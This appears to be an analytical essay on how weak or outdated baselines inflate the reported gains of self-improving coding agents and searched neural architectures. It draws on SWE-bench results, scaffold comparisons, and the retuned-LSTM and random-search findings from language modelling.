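Live-SWE-agent's gains of 3 to 5 points are much smaller than the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But much of that rise brought a weak agent up to the level of existing ones, while Live-SWE-agent started from an existing one. If its gains are real, nearly all of them come from the new design.

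Even a strong starting agent isn't always the best reference. With Gemini 3 Pro, Google's own scaffold scored 76.2%, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, so the gain splits like this:

77.4 − 74.2 = (76.2 − 74.2) + (77.4 − 76.2) = 2.0 + 1.2

On SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages, Xia and colleagues compared Live-SWE-agent with SWE-agent, not mini-SWE-agent. Both used Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Live-SWE-agent scored 45.8%, and SWE-agent's score on the benchmark's leaderboard was 43.6%. The difference is about 16 tasks, or slightly more than one standard error. Without a score for mini-SWE-agent, this comparison can't show whether Live-SWE-agent did better because it wrote its own tools.

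### Against agents produced by a search

Xia and colleagues also compared Live-SWE-agent with three earlier self-improving agents, using GPT-5 mini and the 60 tasks from the Huxley-Gödel Machine paper. They took the earlier agents' scores from that paper, the highest of which was the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 56.7%. Live-SWE-agent scored 65.0%, without the hundreds of hours of computation that the earlier agents' searches needed. Those searches had used the same 60 tasks, which gave the earlier agents an advantage.

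The table omits mini-SWE-agent, the agent Live-SWE-agent starts from. If mini-SWE-agent solved these tasks at the same rate as the full benchmark, it would have solved about 36, compared with 34 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 39 for Live-SWE-agent. So perhaps two of Live-SWE-agent's five extra tasks came from starting with a better agent, and the whole five-task lead is small enough to be due to chance.

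This comparison leaves out the Huxley-Gödel Machine's larger run, on all 500 tasks with GPT-5 mini. Mini-SWE-agent's 59.8% supplies the hand-designed score that was missing for splitting that run's gain:

61.4 − 53.2 = (59.8 − 53.2) + (61.4 − 59.8) = 6.6 + 1.6

After 8,000 task attempts, the evolved agent solved eight more tasks than a 100-line agent on the tasks that had guided its search. Live-SWE-agent scored 63.0%, solving eight more than the evolved agent. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

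### The ablations

Xia and colleagues tested which of the two prompt changes mattered by running Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 50 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| Version | Tasks solved (%) | Tools written per task |
|---|---|---|
| No tool writing (mini-SWE-agent) | 62.0 | 0 |
| Tool instructions, no reflection message | 64.0 | 2.92 |
| Full method | 76.0 | 3.28 |

The 14-point gain here is almost three times the 4.8-point gain on the full benchmark, so this sample overstates the method's benefit. The differences between rows are one task and six tasks.

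The reflection message accounts for 12 of the 14 points, yet it hardly changed the number of tools. It may have led to better tools, as Xia and colleagues believe. It may also have helped simply by making the model stop and think after each command. Testing a reflection message that doesn't mention tools would separate these explanations.

### Independent runs in 2026

In *SWE-Doctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran both agents as baselines for a new method. They used five newer models and tested on the 436 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 107 Python bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

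| Model | Verified: mini-SWE-agent (%) | Verified: Live-SWE-agent (%) | Difference | Pro: mini-SWE-agent (%) | Pro: Live-SWE-agent (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8 | 72.5 | −4.3 | 55.1 | 57.9 | +2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 67.4 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 44.9 | 40.2 | −4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.6 | 74.3 | +0.7 | 45.8 | 51.4 | +5.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.2 | 72.2 | −3.0 | 57.9 | 52.3 | −5.6 |
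| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 75.5 | 72.7 | −2.8 | 48.6 | 55.1 | +6.5 |
| Average | 73.7 | 71.8 | −1.9 | 50.5 | 51.4 | +0.9 |

On SWE-bench Verified, Live-SWE-agent improved results with only one of these five models, by three tasks, whereas Xia and colleagues had found gains with all four models they tested. On SWE-bench Pro, it did better with three models and worse with two, for a net gain of five tasks in 535 attempts.

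The GPT-5.4 mini results show that a single run is weak evidence of which agent is better. In one run on the 107 Pro tasks, Live-SWE-agent scored 4.7 points lower than mini-SWE-agent. When Guo and colleagues ran both agents five times on a sample of 50 tasks, Live-SWE-agent scored 2.8 points higher on average (45.2% against 42.4%). Its clearest advantage was cost, which averaged $0.40 per Pro task, compared with $0.52 for mini-SWE-agent.

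Since none of the models overlap with the original ones, it is plausible either that newer models are so good with the command line that their own tools no longer help, or that the original gains came partly from the reused baselines. Running both agents side by side with Claude 4.5 Sonnet on all 500 tasks would help decide between these explanations, and would cost about $620 at the published rates.

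*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how coding agents fail, includes runs of Live-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. It lists 176 failures for GPT-5 and 214 for GPT-5 mini. These lists may be incomplete, since the paper's counts for other agents leave out some failures, so the scores were at most 64.8% and 57.2%. Both are below the 68.4% and 63.0% that Xia and colleagues reported with the same models, and slightly below mini-SWE-agent's published scores. Kim and colleagues didn't run mini-SWE-agent, so their setup might have lowered its score too. Still, together with Guo and colleagues' results, these runs leave little support for a general gain of 3 to 5 points.

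### Does a strong start hide real ability?

Someone defending weak starting agents could reply that this happens when there is too little room for improvement. An agent that starts at 74% can gain at most 26 points, and fewer in practice because some of the benchmark's tasks are faulty, so a good method might look useless.

In the original results, Live-SWE-agent's gains didn't shrink as starting scores rose, which they should have done if lack of room for improvement were the main problem. Its net gain was 8% of the tasks that mini-SWE-agent had failed with GPT-5 mini, 10% with GPT-5, 16% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 12% with Gemini 3 Pro.

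GPT-5 nano, the weakest model, had the most room to improve but did worst, falling from 44% to 14% on the 50 ablation tasks. Xia and colleagues read its logs and found that it misunderstood the purpose of making tools and often got stuck in a loop. GPT-5 mini lost one task, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained two, Claude 4 Sonnet three and GPT-5 four. Kim and colleagues' runs with Qwen3-Coder-30B fit this pattern. SWE-agent scored 52.6% and Live-SWE-agent at most 22.8%, though connection problems with some Qwen models may have contributed.

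These comparisons can't isolate the effect of headroom, because weaker models are also worse at writing tools. Keeping the same model and changing the tasks is a better test. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 40% in mini-SWE-agent and 46% in Live-SWE-agent. Live-SWE-agent solved three more tasks than mini-SWE-agent, which left 30 unsolved.

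Guo and colleagues' own method, SWE-Doctor, provides the most direct test of whether mini-SWE-agent left room for improvement. It leaves the agent's code unchanged but first writes tests for each behaviour described in the issue, runs them in a debugger and gives the agent the resulting diagnosis. On the 107 SWE-bench Pro tasks, with the same five models, this raised the average score from 50.5% to 59.4%, a gain of 8.9 points. Live-SWE-agent gained 0.9 points from the same starting agent.

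The objection is stronger on SWE-bench Verified, where SWE-Doctor gained only 2.0 points, the same as Google's scaffold gained over mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro. Improvements this small are hard to measure. Researchers would need roughly 1,400 tasks, with one attempt per task, to have an 80% chance of detecting even a true gain of 3.5 points. Researchers who start with a strong agent therefore need to do more testing or use a benchmark on which better scaffolds make more difference.

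You can't tell from the number of unsolved tasks which benchmarks those are. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, reports scores for mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent with two DeepSeek models. On SWE-bench Lite, mini-SWE-agent scored 55.7% with both models, and SWE-agent was about 3 points ahead. On Claw-SWE-Bench Lite, mini-SWE-agent's scores were similar, at 58.8% and 56.3%, but SWE-agent was ahead by 17.5 and 21.3 points. A self-improvement run that started from mini-SWE-agent on that benchmark could gain 17 points and still do no better than SWE-agent.

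## The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard: how fast agent baselines age

Mini-SWE-agent solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4 in July 2025 and 97% with Claude Opus 5 in September 2026. Most of the difference comes from the models, since the agent itself changed little. The baseline scores in a self-improvement paper from 2025 therefore look low today, and a reader has to work out whether the researchers chose a weak baseline or one that was competitive at the time.

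### Reference scores from October 2024 to September 2026

No single leaderboard covers the whole period. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, studied the official leaderboard as it stood on 18 September 2025. Developers announced some results themselves, including Augment Code in *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* (2025) and Xingyao Wang, for OpenHands, in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (2025). The latest scores come from the SWE-bench page of Vals AI, a company that tests language models. It runs almost every model on that page in mini-SWE-agent.

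| Date reported | Agent and model | Score (%) | Kind of agent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic's scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0 | simple | Anthropic |
| 31 March 2025 | Augment's agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 | 65.4 | open | Augment Code |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic's multi-attempt system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.3 | closed | Augment Code |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenHands, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.0 | open, checked | Zhang and colleagues |
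| 17 April 2025 | OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, best of five attempts | 66.4 | open | Wang |
| July 2025 | mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | simple, open | SWE-bench |
| 18 September 2025 | best entry from an open-source community | 70.8 | open | Martinez and Franch |
| 18 September 2025 | best entry of any kind | 76.8 | not stated | Martinez and Franch |
| November 2025 | mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | simple, open | Xia and colleagues |
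| February 2026 | best score of any kind | 80.9 | not stated | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.8 | simple, open | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.8 | closed | Vals AI |
| 1 September 2026 | mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 5 | 97.0 | simple, open | Vals AI |

The simplest agents gained 48 points in 23 months, an average of about 2 points a month, though the gains were uneven. At that average pace, a reference score will be about 12 points out of date if the paper takes six months to come out.

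The 85.8% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is a lower bound on the best score by a closed agent in 2026, because Vals AI tested very few closed agents.

Beating most of the leaderboard was never a demanding standard. Martinez and Franch counted 133 entries, with a median score of 46.6%. In September 2025 an agent could have outscored more than half of them and still scored lower than Anthropic's two-tool scaffold did in October 2024.

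### Better models or better scaffolds

The timeline mixes two causes, since the agents and the models both changed. Dai and colleagues provide a way to separate them, because they list scores for OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent with the same models:

| Model | OpenHands (%) | mini-SWE-agent (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.0 | 23.9 | −1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.6 | 39.6 | 9.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.0 | 52.8 | 5.2 |
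| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 64.6 | 55.4 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.0 | 64.8 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 0.2 |

Suppose a team moved from mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4. Its score would rise by 15.2 points:

68.0 − 52.8 = (64.8 − 52.8) + (68.0 − 64.8) = 12.0 + 3.2

The new model accounts for 12.0 points and the more elaborate scaffold for 3.2. Changing the scaffold first would make the split 10.0 and 5.2, so the model contributes about two thirds or more either way. Augment Code's engineers also found, while building their agent, that scores depended mostly on the model. They reported that different edit and Bash tools made no difference and that choosing among several attempts added 3 to 8%.

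Dai and colleagues use such results to propose an "Agent Complexity Law", which says that the gap between simple and elaborate agents shrinks as models improve. The advantage of OpenHands falls from 9.0 points with GPT-4.1 to 0.2 with Claude Opus 4. But it is 9.2 points with Qwen3-Coder 480B, a much stronger model than GPT-4.1 on this benchmark, and slightly negative with GPT-4.1-mini, the weakest model in the table. The drop from 3.2 to 0.2 between the two Claude 4 models is small enough to be noise, since each difference has a standard error of about 2 points.

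The choice of simple agent matters too. OpenHands' lead over Lita-mini grew from 9.4 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 10.2 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 12.6 with Claude Opus 4. Both simple agents have only a terminal, but mini-SWE-agent's prompt recommends steps for fixing bugs, which may be why it kept up with OpenHands when Lita-mini didn't.

Figures in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* show the same narrowing, though the gaps are larger. The model provider's own scaffold beat mini-SWE-agent by 10.9 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.8 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 with Gemini 3 Pro. SWE-agent scored 72.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 7.5 points more than mini-SWE-agent. So in mid-2025 mini-SWE-agent was a convenient reference agent but not the strongest.

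By 2026, more elaborate agents sometimes scored lower than mini-SWE-agent. On Vals AI's SWE-bench page, mini-SWE-agent scored 88.6% with Claude Opus 4.8, and Claude Code scored 85.8% with the same model. With GPT-5.5, mini-SWE-agent scored 82.6%, while OpenAI's Codex scored 76.4% and another commercial agent, Factory, scored 76.2%. Differences in effort may partly explain these gaps. With Claude Opus 4.8, mini-SWE-agent cost $1.92 and took over nine minutes per task, while Claude Code cost $0.67 and took just over two minutes. Unlike a benchmark agent, a commercial product has reason to stop early because people are waiting for it.

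### How far the scaffold moves scores in 2026

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the other two. With 50 tasks, even the 8-point gap is barely distinguishable from zero.

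They also gave all three scaffolds almost the same system prompt. That makes the comparison cleaner, but the scaffolds might differ more with their usual prompts.

Their other headline result is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Much of this difference may come from how the scaffolds count tokens, which Vats and Golev mention as a possible factor. Goose's total with Qwen averages about 750 tokens a turn, too few for an agent that sends the whole conversation to the model every turn.

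Larger tests on other coding benchmarks also find modest effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports results for three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in whether an agent succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. If agents solve about half of the tasks, the scaffold's share corresponds to success rates that typically differ from the average across scaffolds by 2 or 3 percentage points. The model's share corresponds to about 8 points.

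The model makers' own scaffolds do not reliably help either. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of 53 engineering tasks with three runs per scaffold, mini-SWE-agent scored 75.5% with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Codex scored 73.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Code scored 69.8% with Claude Opus 5. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares three other scaffolds with mini-SWE-agent on four models, using 58 chains of coding requests. None of the 12 combinations raised the score above mini-SWE-agent's, and five clearly lowered it.

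A bad match between model and scaffold can still lower scores substantially. In *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents respect constraints, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5% in OpenCode and 30.8% in Cline, while Qwen-3.5-Flash scored 14.1 points higher in Cline than in OpenCode. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 72% of the 50 tasks in *SWE-bench Verified Mini* with SWE-agent and 40% with a general-purpose agent.

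Competent coding scaffolds now tend to score within a few points of one another, but some scaffolds still do poorly even with a strong model. A self-improvement run that gains 30 points in 2026 most likely started from a poor scaffold or one poorly matched to its model. Researchers also can't assume that one reference agent suits every model. On 45 SWE-bench tasks in *When Agents Fail* (2026), Codex had the highest average score for two of four models and OpenCode for the other two.

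### What had aged in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper

Zhang and colleagues chose OpenHands, the highest-scoring checked open-source entry on a leaderboard snapshot from 16 April 2025. Because the snapshot is dated, readers can see which other entries were available at the time.

With unchecked entries included and any model allowed, the best open agent had scored at least 65.4% by that day. The figure was at least 66.4% when the paper came out in May, at least 70.8% in September 2025, when ICLR submissions were due, and at least 78.8% by June 2026. The ICLR version of the paper still uses the April 2025 snapshot.

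Most of this doesn't count against the paper. Both the evolved agent and OpenHands ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a comparison with Augment's agent, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would largely have compared the two models. The scores from July 2025 onward didn't exist yet.

Two problems were there from the start. Anthropic's simple scaffold is absent, although it was already six months old at the time of the snapshot. Zhang and colleagues also write, when discussing costs, that their method "achieves SoTA-level performance" (SoTA means state of the art). This is true among checked open-source agents, a restriction they state elsewhere, but an unchecked open-source agent had scored 15 points higher than theirs 16 days before the snapshot.

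The evolved agent's 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a borderline case. One day after the snapshot, Wang reported that OpenHands scored 60.6% with a single attempt and 66.4% when a trained model picked the best of five. The improvement was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of attempts, so three attempts, the evolved agent's maximum, would score about 64 or 65%. Zhang and colleagues couldn't have known this on 16 April, but they had six weeks to add it before their paper came out. The comparison is loose because OpenHands ran on all 500 tasks and used a model trained specially to choose among its attempts.

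### Why scores from different years don't line up

Scores listed under the same agent name may come from different test setups. Besides the switch to function calling in version 2 of mini-SWE-agent, the temperature setting changed: SWE-bench's maintainers set it to zero with version 1 where the model allowed it, but leave it unset with version 2. They say they make general fixes and clarify the prompt but don't tune the agent for higher scores. Some of the rise from 65% to 97% may still come from such changes.

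Two organisations can get different results for the same agent and model. Mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5 scored 65.0% in the results that Xia and colleagues used and 69.0% in Vals AI's run. With Gemini 3 Pro, it scored 74.2% and 76.4%. This 2.2-point difference is as large as the lead Google's own scaffold appeared to have over mini-SWE-agent.

Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, then retested important models. Scores rose significantly, and its default chart now leaves out earlier results. If a researcher took a baseline from the old chart and ran a new agent in the new setup, the difference in scores would include the effect of the upgrade as well as that of the agent.

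The set of tasks varies too. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the rest don't run reliably on its machines, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by up to 3.2 points, but for GPT-5 mini the change was 0.1.

Willison (2026) notes in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that the official leaderboard's maintainers update it infrequently. Since 18 November 2025, they have also accepted Verified entries only from academic and research teams with open methods and peer-reviewed publications, according to SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*. This makes the top entry even less likely to be the best agent available.

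### Retirement of the benchmark

In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only 6 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI asked whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. Its reviewers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. In 35.5% of them, the hidden tests required details that the issue didn't specify. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never names, so a correct fix with another function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue didn't mention.

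A model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage on such tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While reasoning about one of them, it recalled Django's release notes, which mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the issue didn't clearly specify. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores.

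The later scores make this worry more serious. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so if the tests were the same, it passed at least about 67 of the roughly 82 faulty tasks that OpenAI had judged extremely difficult or impossible. It may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, or OpenAI may have overestimated how much the faults mattered.

OpenAI recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a cleaned-up successor with 642 tasks, followed in October 2026. By then, Vals AI had archived SWE-bench Verified as saturated, meaning that the best models solve nearly all of its tasks.

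With Claude Opus 5, a better scaffold could add at most 3 points to mini-SWE-agent's score. Researchers could still use SWE-bench Verified with a weaker model, since mini-SWE-agent fails to solve 196 tasks when it runs GPT-5 mini, but memorisation would make the results harder to interpret.

### Keeping a comparison usable

Dating the leaderboard snapshot is easy, and Zhang and colleagues deserve credit for doing it. The date is most useful when reported with the criteria for choosing the rival agent and the best score those criteria excluded. They could have added one sentence giving Augment's 65.4% and explaining that it came from a newer model.

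Researchers need to rerun the rival agent themselves, with the same model, tasks, time limit and number of attempts as their own agent, because a date doesn't correct for differences in models, versions and limits. At Vals AI's reported costs, running mini-SWE-agent on all 500 tasks takes about $645 with Claude Opus 5 and $50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 96.4%. Either amount is a small fraction of what the Darwin Gödel Machine's search cost.

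Publishing the final agent, with its prompts and settings, lets others repeat the comparison when new models appear. Zhang and colleagues released their code, so anyone could compare their evolved agent with mini-SWE-agent on SWE-Bench Pro V2, using the same 2026 model for both. The evolved agent might still lead because it writes several candidate fixes and tests them. If its lead disappeared, the features that the search discovered would be outdated, like the model they were meant to help.

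## Language models: the older network that won after retuning

Agent baselines go out of date as new models appear. A baseline can also be weak because nobody has retrained an old method with the techniques and tuning effort that newer methods get. In language modelling, for example, researchers in 2017 retuned a network design from the 1990s and found that it beat two newer designs, one of which came from an automated search.

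### The LSTM, perplexity and hyperparameters

The old design was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it reads a text one word at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each word to the next. Earlier recurrent networks had trouble learning connections between distant words, because the error signal that drives training shrank or grew at every step on its way back through the text. The LSTM eases this problem by keeping a memory that it updates mainly by addition:

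new memory = f × old memory + i × new content

Here f and i are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current word and its state. When f is close to 1, the old memory passes through almost unchanged, and so does the error signal.

A language model of this kind gives a probability to every word that might come next. Its usual score is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

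where p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1/60 would have a perplexity of 60, as if it were guessing evenly among 60 words. Lower is better.

Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate and the dropout rates. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the network's parameters. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, which makes it harder for the network to memorise a small training text. Dropout rates matter a lot on Penn Treebank, the standard benchmark of the time, because it is a small collection of newspaper text with a vocabulary of only 10,000 words.

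### Two designs that claimed to beat it

In *Recurrent Highway Networks*, Zilly, Srivastava and colleagues (2016) passed the network's state through several layers of computation between one word and the next. Increasing the number of layers from one to ten lowered perplexity on Penn Treebank from 90.6 to 65.4 without adding parameters. They note that the one-layer version is essentially a basic variant of the LSTM, so their main result compares a new design with its own weak starting point.

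The other design came from neural architecture search, in which a program looks for a good network structure. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained a controller network to propose designs for the recurrent cell, the unit that updates the state at each word. The system trained each proposed cell briefly and rewarded the controller more for lower perplexity. The controller could try up to 15,000 cells. Zoph and Le then ran a grid search over learning rate, dropout and other settings for the winning cell, and trained it at larger sizes. The best version reached a perplexity of 62.4, which was 3.6 points better than the 66.0 they listed for the Recurrent Highway Network.

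The LSTM scores in this comparison came from earlier papers, so the LSTMs had only the tuning their developers had given them. The winning cell was chosen from thousands of candidates and tuned with a grid search.

### One tuner for all three

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tuned all three designs with Google Vizier, an automatic tuner that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next settings to try. Vizier adjusted the learning rate, three dropout rates (four for deep LSTMs), weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and the share of parameters spent on representing input words. They tuned each design under the same two size limits, 10 million and 24 million parameters, until the results seemed to have stopped improving. This took about 1,500 trials for a four-layer LSTM, whereas a grid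 with five values for each of six settings would have needed 15,625.

The tuner chose settings by their perplexity on validation text, and the scores below come from separate test text. Melis and colleagues also tested Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles about twice the size of Penn Treebank. The "before" columns give the best earlier score for a model of roughly similar size.

| Design | Penn Treebank: before | 10M, retuned | 24M, retuned | Wikitext-2: before | 10M, retuned | 24M, retuned |
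|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 87.7 | 69.1 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 63.5 | 62.2 | none listed | 79.5 | 75.6 |
| Machine-designed cell | 64.0 | 62.7 | 59.7 | none listed | 75.9 | 69.8 |

After retuning, the LSTM went from last to first on Penn Treebank. All three designs improved, but at the larger size the LSTM gained 10.7 points, compared with 3.2 for the Recurrent Highway Network and 4.3 for the machine-designed cell. Melis and colleagues think the newer designs gained less because their inventors had already tuned them, which they say is nearly unavoidable when developing a model. They can't rule out that their setup favoured the LSTM.

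A tuned LSTM also changes what the Recurrent Highway Network's original result means. With the one-layer, 24-million-parameter LSTM as the reference, which scored 59.5, the improvement splits like this (start minus final, since lower is better):

90.6 − 65.4 = (90.6 − 59.5) + (59.5 − 65.4) = 31.1 − 5.9

More than the whole improvement was recovery. Zilly and colleagues couldn't have known this, since nobody had published such an LSTM score in 2016.

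The result against the machine-designed cell is closer than the ranking suggests. Melis and colleagues retrained their best models from different random starting values and concluded that a gap of 1.0 is a robust difference. The four-layer LSTM led by more than that on Penn Treebank, at 1.4, but they tried the LSTM at three depths and the machine-designed cell only with one layer. The one-layer LSTM led by just 0.2. On Wikitext-2, the one-layer LSTM led by 3.9 points at the larger size and 6.8 at the smaller. The search had chosen the cell for its performance on Penn Treebank, and Melis and colleagues suggest it may have overfitted to that dataset, though they say they would need results for deeper versions to be sure.

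Results on Wikitext-2 also show how easily unequal tuning can reverse a result. Earlier researchers had reused settings tuned for Penn Treebank. An LSTM with 24 million parameters scored 76.3 with such settings, and tuning it on Wikitext-2 improved its score to 65.9. If Melis and colleagues had tuned only the machine-designed cell on Wikitext-2, it would have appeared to beat the LSTM by 6.5 points.

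The winning LSTM added two newer techniques to the 1997 design, a form of dropout and a single table of word representations shared between its input and output. Removing that form of dropout worsened the four-layer version's score from 58.3 to 64.5, and removing only the shared table worsened it to 63.2. Each change was larger than the Recurrent Highway Network's original 3.6-point lead. Any of the designs could use both techniques, so giving them only to the newer design would have made their effect look like an advantage of the design itself.

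This case is the closest precedent for searches over agents. A program generated thousands of candidate cells and scored them on a benchmark, and its creators compared the winner's score with published scores for hand-designed cells. The search found a competitive cell, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine found an agent about as good as Anthropic's scaffold. But the cell's apparent advantage over hand-designed ones came mostly from a difference in tuning.

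On enwik8, a dataset where the model predicts Wikipedia text character by character, the retuned LSTM only tied with the Recurrent Highway Network. Both scored 1.30 bits per character, another measure of prediction error. That was worse than the 1.27 that Zilly and colleagues had reported for the Recurrent Highway Network, probably because Melis and colleagues trained for about a tenth as long.

Merity, Keskar and Socher (2018), in *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales*, then trained an LSTM to 1.232 on enwik8 in two days on a single graphics processor (GPU). On the character version of Penn Treebank, their LSTM scored 1.175, compared with the published score of 1.214 for the machine-designed cell. Zoph and Le had earlier trained an LSTM on that task in the same setup as their cell, and the cell had won by 1.228 to 1.243. A shared setup is fairer than a copied score,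 but it doesn't guarantee that the settings suit both designs. The later comparison is biased toward the LSTM, because Merity and colleagues tuned the LSTM but copied the cell's score. They also trained 200 networks with random settings, using a faster relative of the LSTM, and found that dropout rates affected perplexity much more than the number or size of the layers.

### Architecture search against random search

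*Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, which cut the computation needed for architecture search more than a thousandfold by letting all candidate designs share one set of parameters. Its cell beat Zoph and Le's by more than 6 points on Penn Treebank, an improvement that the paper calls "only due to the cell's architecture". But Melis and colleagues had already lowered the score of Zoph and Le's cell from 64.0 to 59.7 by retuning it, without changing its architecture. ENAS's published score of 56.3 is 3.4 points better than the retuned cell's.

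The tuned LSTM was one missing baseline, and a search that picks designs at random was another. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) recommends two such baselines. Random sampling returns a single random design, which shows how good a typical design is in the search space that people have laid out. Random search tries many random designs and keeps the best, which shows how much one can gain just by trying many designs.

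Some earlier papers had included random search but tried very few designs. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) reports that the ENAS researchers tried one random design, while the researchers behind DARTS, a leading method, tried 8 on Penn Treebank and 24 on the image benchmark CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar tested two versions of random search, with about as much computation as DARTS. The first trains many designs briefly, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times longer and repeats. It tried more than 300 designs on Penn Treebank and more than 700 on CIFAR-10. The second uses shared parameters, as ENAS does, but picks the designs at random.

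| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 average error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, 8 or 24 designs | 59.4 | 3.29 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03 |
| Random search with shared parameters | 55.5 | 2.85 |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76 |
| LSTM with tuned settings | 56.3 | not applicable |

DARTS at first appeared to lead random search by 3.7 perplexity points on Penn Treebank. The lead fell to 0.7 when random search used early stopping and tried more designs, and with shared parameters random search beat DARTS by 0.2. On CIFAR-10, the same changes reduced the lead from 0.53 percentage points to 0.27 and then to 0.09, so DARTS may still have a small advantage there. On Penn Treebank, an LSTM with well-chosen settings and no architecture search came within a point of the best searched cells.

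The 55.5 was also partly luck. When Li and Talwalkar repeated that search with different random seeds, they got 56.5, and on CIFAR-10 the average over six runs was 2.92%. They had also tried four configurations of the method on Penn Treebank before choosing one. The results support the claim that random search comes close to DARTS, but not the claim that it is better.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, used the even simpler baseline of random sampling. They took eight search methods and five image datasets. For each combination, they ran the search eight times, drew eight random designs from the same space, and trained all of them in the same way. Their measure was

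relative improvement = 100 × (searched accuracy − random accuracy) / random accuracy

The searched designs' improvement over the random ones ranged from −3.44% to +2.87%, and in 13 of the 40 combinations they were worse. One method, PDARTS, did better than the random designs on all five datasets, by 0.2 to 1.2%.

The space of designs explains much of this. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random designs from the space that DARTS searches, and every one scored between 96.18% and 97.56% on CIFAR-10. People had built the space so well that it contained hardly any bad designs. The training procedure made a bigger difference than the search. The most elaborate procedure beat the simplest by more than 3 percentage points, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69.

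A search can achieve more in a space with more variation. In *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), random search trained 2,000 designs from NASBench-101, a public collection of designs with known accuracies. It reached 93.66% accuracy on average, while the best possible was 94.18%. Zoph and Le had also compared their controller with random search in their much larger space, and the controller found a better best cell and a better average among the top cells. So their search did help, even though the comparison with hand-designed cells didn't hold up.

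### The expected best of n tries

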